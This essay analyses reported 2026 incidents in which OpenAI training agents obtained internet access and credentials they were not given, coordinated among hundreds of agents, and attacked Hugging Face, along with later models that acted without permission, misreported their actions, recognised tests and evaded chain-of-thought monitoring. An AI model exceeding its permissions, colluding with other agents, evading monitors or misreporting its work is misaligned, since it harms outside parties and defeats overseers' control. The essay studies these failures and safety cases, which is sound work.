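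The July incident gives this view some support. Many of the precautions that failed or were missing were ordinary. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise its infrastructure in the same benchmark could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

But the incident also shows that a system can acquire power that nobody gave it. It happened during a test of a research model, which is supposed to be one of the less important jobs in which a system can prove itself before anyone trusts it with more. OpenAI had not granted the agents internet access or passwords for Hugging Face, and they obtained both. An operator therefore can't tell how much power an agent will have from its permissions alone, and also needs to know how good it is at getting round them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people can test hacking skill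 without a general measure of intelligence. That seems right, but limits on power must then keep up with what the systems can do.

### Whether anyone predicted it

Researchers had predicted this general kind of behaviour. OpenAI recalled an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had argued in 2022 that a sufficiently capable agent would interfere with how people score it. OpenAI's agents tried to do this, although they were much less capable than the agent described in that argument.

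The form of the attack was harder to foresee. Hundreds of agents with different tasks cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An argument about one agent and its reward gives little reason to expect such cooperation. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

OpenAI had already seen much of this behaviour during training. An agent first sent a message to others on 12 May, and by the end of the month an internal team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. But the people who dealt with the overloaded service in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI believes its current monitors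 would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but a failure is easier to detect once people know what it looks like.

Following up a warning or switching on a monitor does not require a theory of intelligence. The lack of one matters more for explaining why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI trains some agents to work together, and it believes others extended this habit to situations where they were supposed to work alone. It also found that agents probed forbidden systems more often as one training run went on, and that the training had rewarded this, which it thinks may have contributed to the incident. These explanations are reasonable guesses, but OpenAI did not derive them from its training methods, and METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose.

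Without a tested explanation, OpenAI can't be sure that its remedies will work. Before its inquiry, METR said that investigators should establish whether a developer's remedies would reliably address the cause of an agent's misbehaviour, The Decoder reports. OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This training might change the models' behaviour in general, or only remove the particular behaviour that OpenAI now tests for. Even a successful learning mechanics might not settle this, because Simon and colleagues consider a model's goals and personality the topics farthest from their own.

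### From weaker models to stronger ones

Developers usually have to decide on precautions for a new model before they have finished testing it, so they rely partly on tests of earlier models, which can be badly misleading. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, so someone who had tested only that model would have had little reason to expect GPT-6 Astra's completion rate of 29.2%.

Even for a single model, a clean record does not rule out a low rate of attacks. A model that attacks in 6% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 48 runs without attacking (0.94⁴⁸). A model that attacks in one run in a thousand has a 95% chance of getting through them, but if a company then gave it 10,000 similar tasks, we would expect about ten attacks. These figures hold if every run samples the same model under the same conditions, but there is no comparable calculation for how a different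 model will behave.

A model's size is also a poor guide to its tendency to break rules. The research model did most of the damage in the July attack, although some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. The two were trained differently, and nobody has a formula for predicting how such differences affect a model's tendency to break rules.

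AI abilities can also improve faster than experts expect. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Between the two Astra models, the typical cost fell from $429 to $168 and the typical time from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

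Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company. The mistake may also partly explain why AISI's prediction failed, but it would not explain the difference between the models if Sol had the same advantage.

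Yudkowsky and Soares's case against building a superintelligence depends partly on this difficulty, because people would have tested their methods only on weaker systems. The evidence from 2026 supports their premise that such tests can mislead. But the tests can still be useful. AISI found the problem in Astra before the model's public release, through an experiment that drew on earlier incidents.

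### Safety cases and GPT-6.1 Astra

A safety case is one way to make these inferences explicit. AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting. Operators of railways and nuclear plants have long written similar documents, and OpenAI made its own proposal for safety cases in September 2026. A safety case doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. It also doesn't require the kind of perfect checker that the containment proof rules out, because it concerns one system in one setting.

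Suppose a developer claims that an agent will not harm outsiders during a test. It estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the agent will escape from its virtual computer, a 1 in 10 chance that the block on internet access will then fail, and a 1 in 10 chance that the monitors will miss what happens. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 10,000, so a developer that ran 20,000 agents should expect about two such failures. In July the failures were not independent, because an agent that found a way past a barrier could tell hundreds of others. The monitors were also off, so they were certain to miss the attack. A safety case would have required somebody to write down the assumption that the agents could not communicate, and the team that had seen messages in May could have corrected it.

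In the simplest safety case, a developer argues that a system lacks the ability to do harm. In 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking, but OpenAI can hardly use it for GPT-6 Astra, which it places in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. OpenAI has to argue instead that the model will behave well or that other barriers will prevent harm. Both claims depend on tests that a model may recognise. In the system card, its report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI acknowledges that this possibility limits what the results show about Astra's behaviour in other settings.

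In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behaviour. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking for permission and failed to describe its actions accurately. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult work, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence on impossible tasks had been one of the causes of the July attack. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication. The decision shows that OpenAI could apply this standard without deciding whether the model was superintelligent. It is weaker evidence that the standard is strict enough, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks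 earlier.

OpenAI's control over its training also remained imperfect. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this was such an alert, they missed that target by about two hours. They still responded much faster than in July.

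OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model showed more signs of recognising tests, evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better in some of them, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground if its models get similar scores while the tests become less trustworthy. His argument about the tests is persuasive, although monitors that saw both the model's reasoning and actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage.

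The company has also resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, this time without internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have internet access either, so a safety case for the new training runs would have to explain why the restriction will work this time, when the models are better at hacking.
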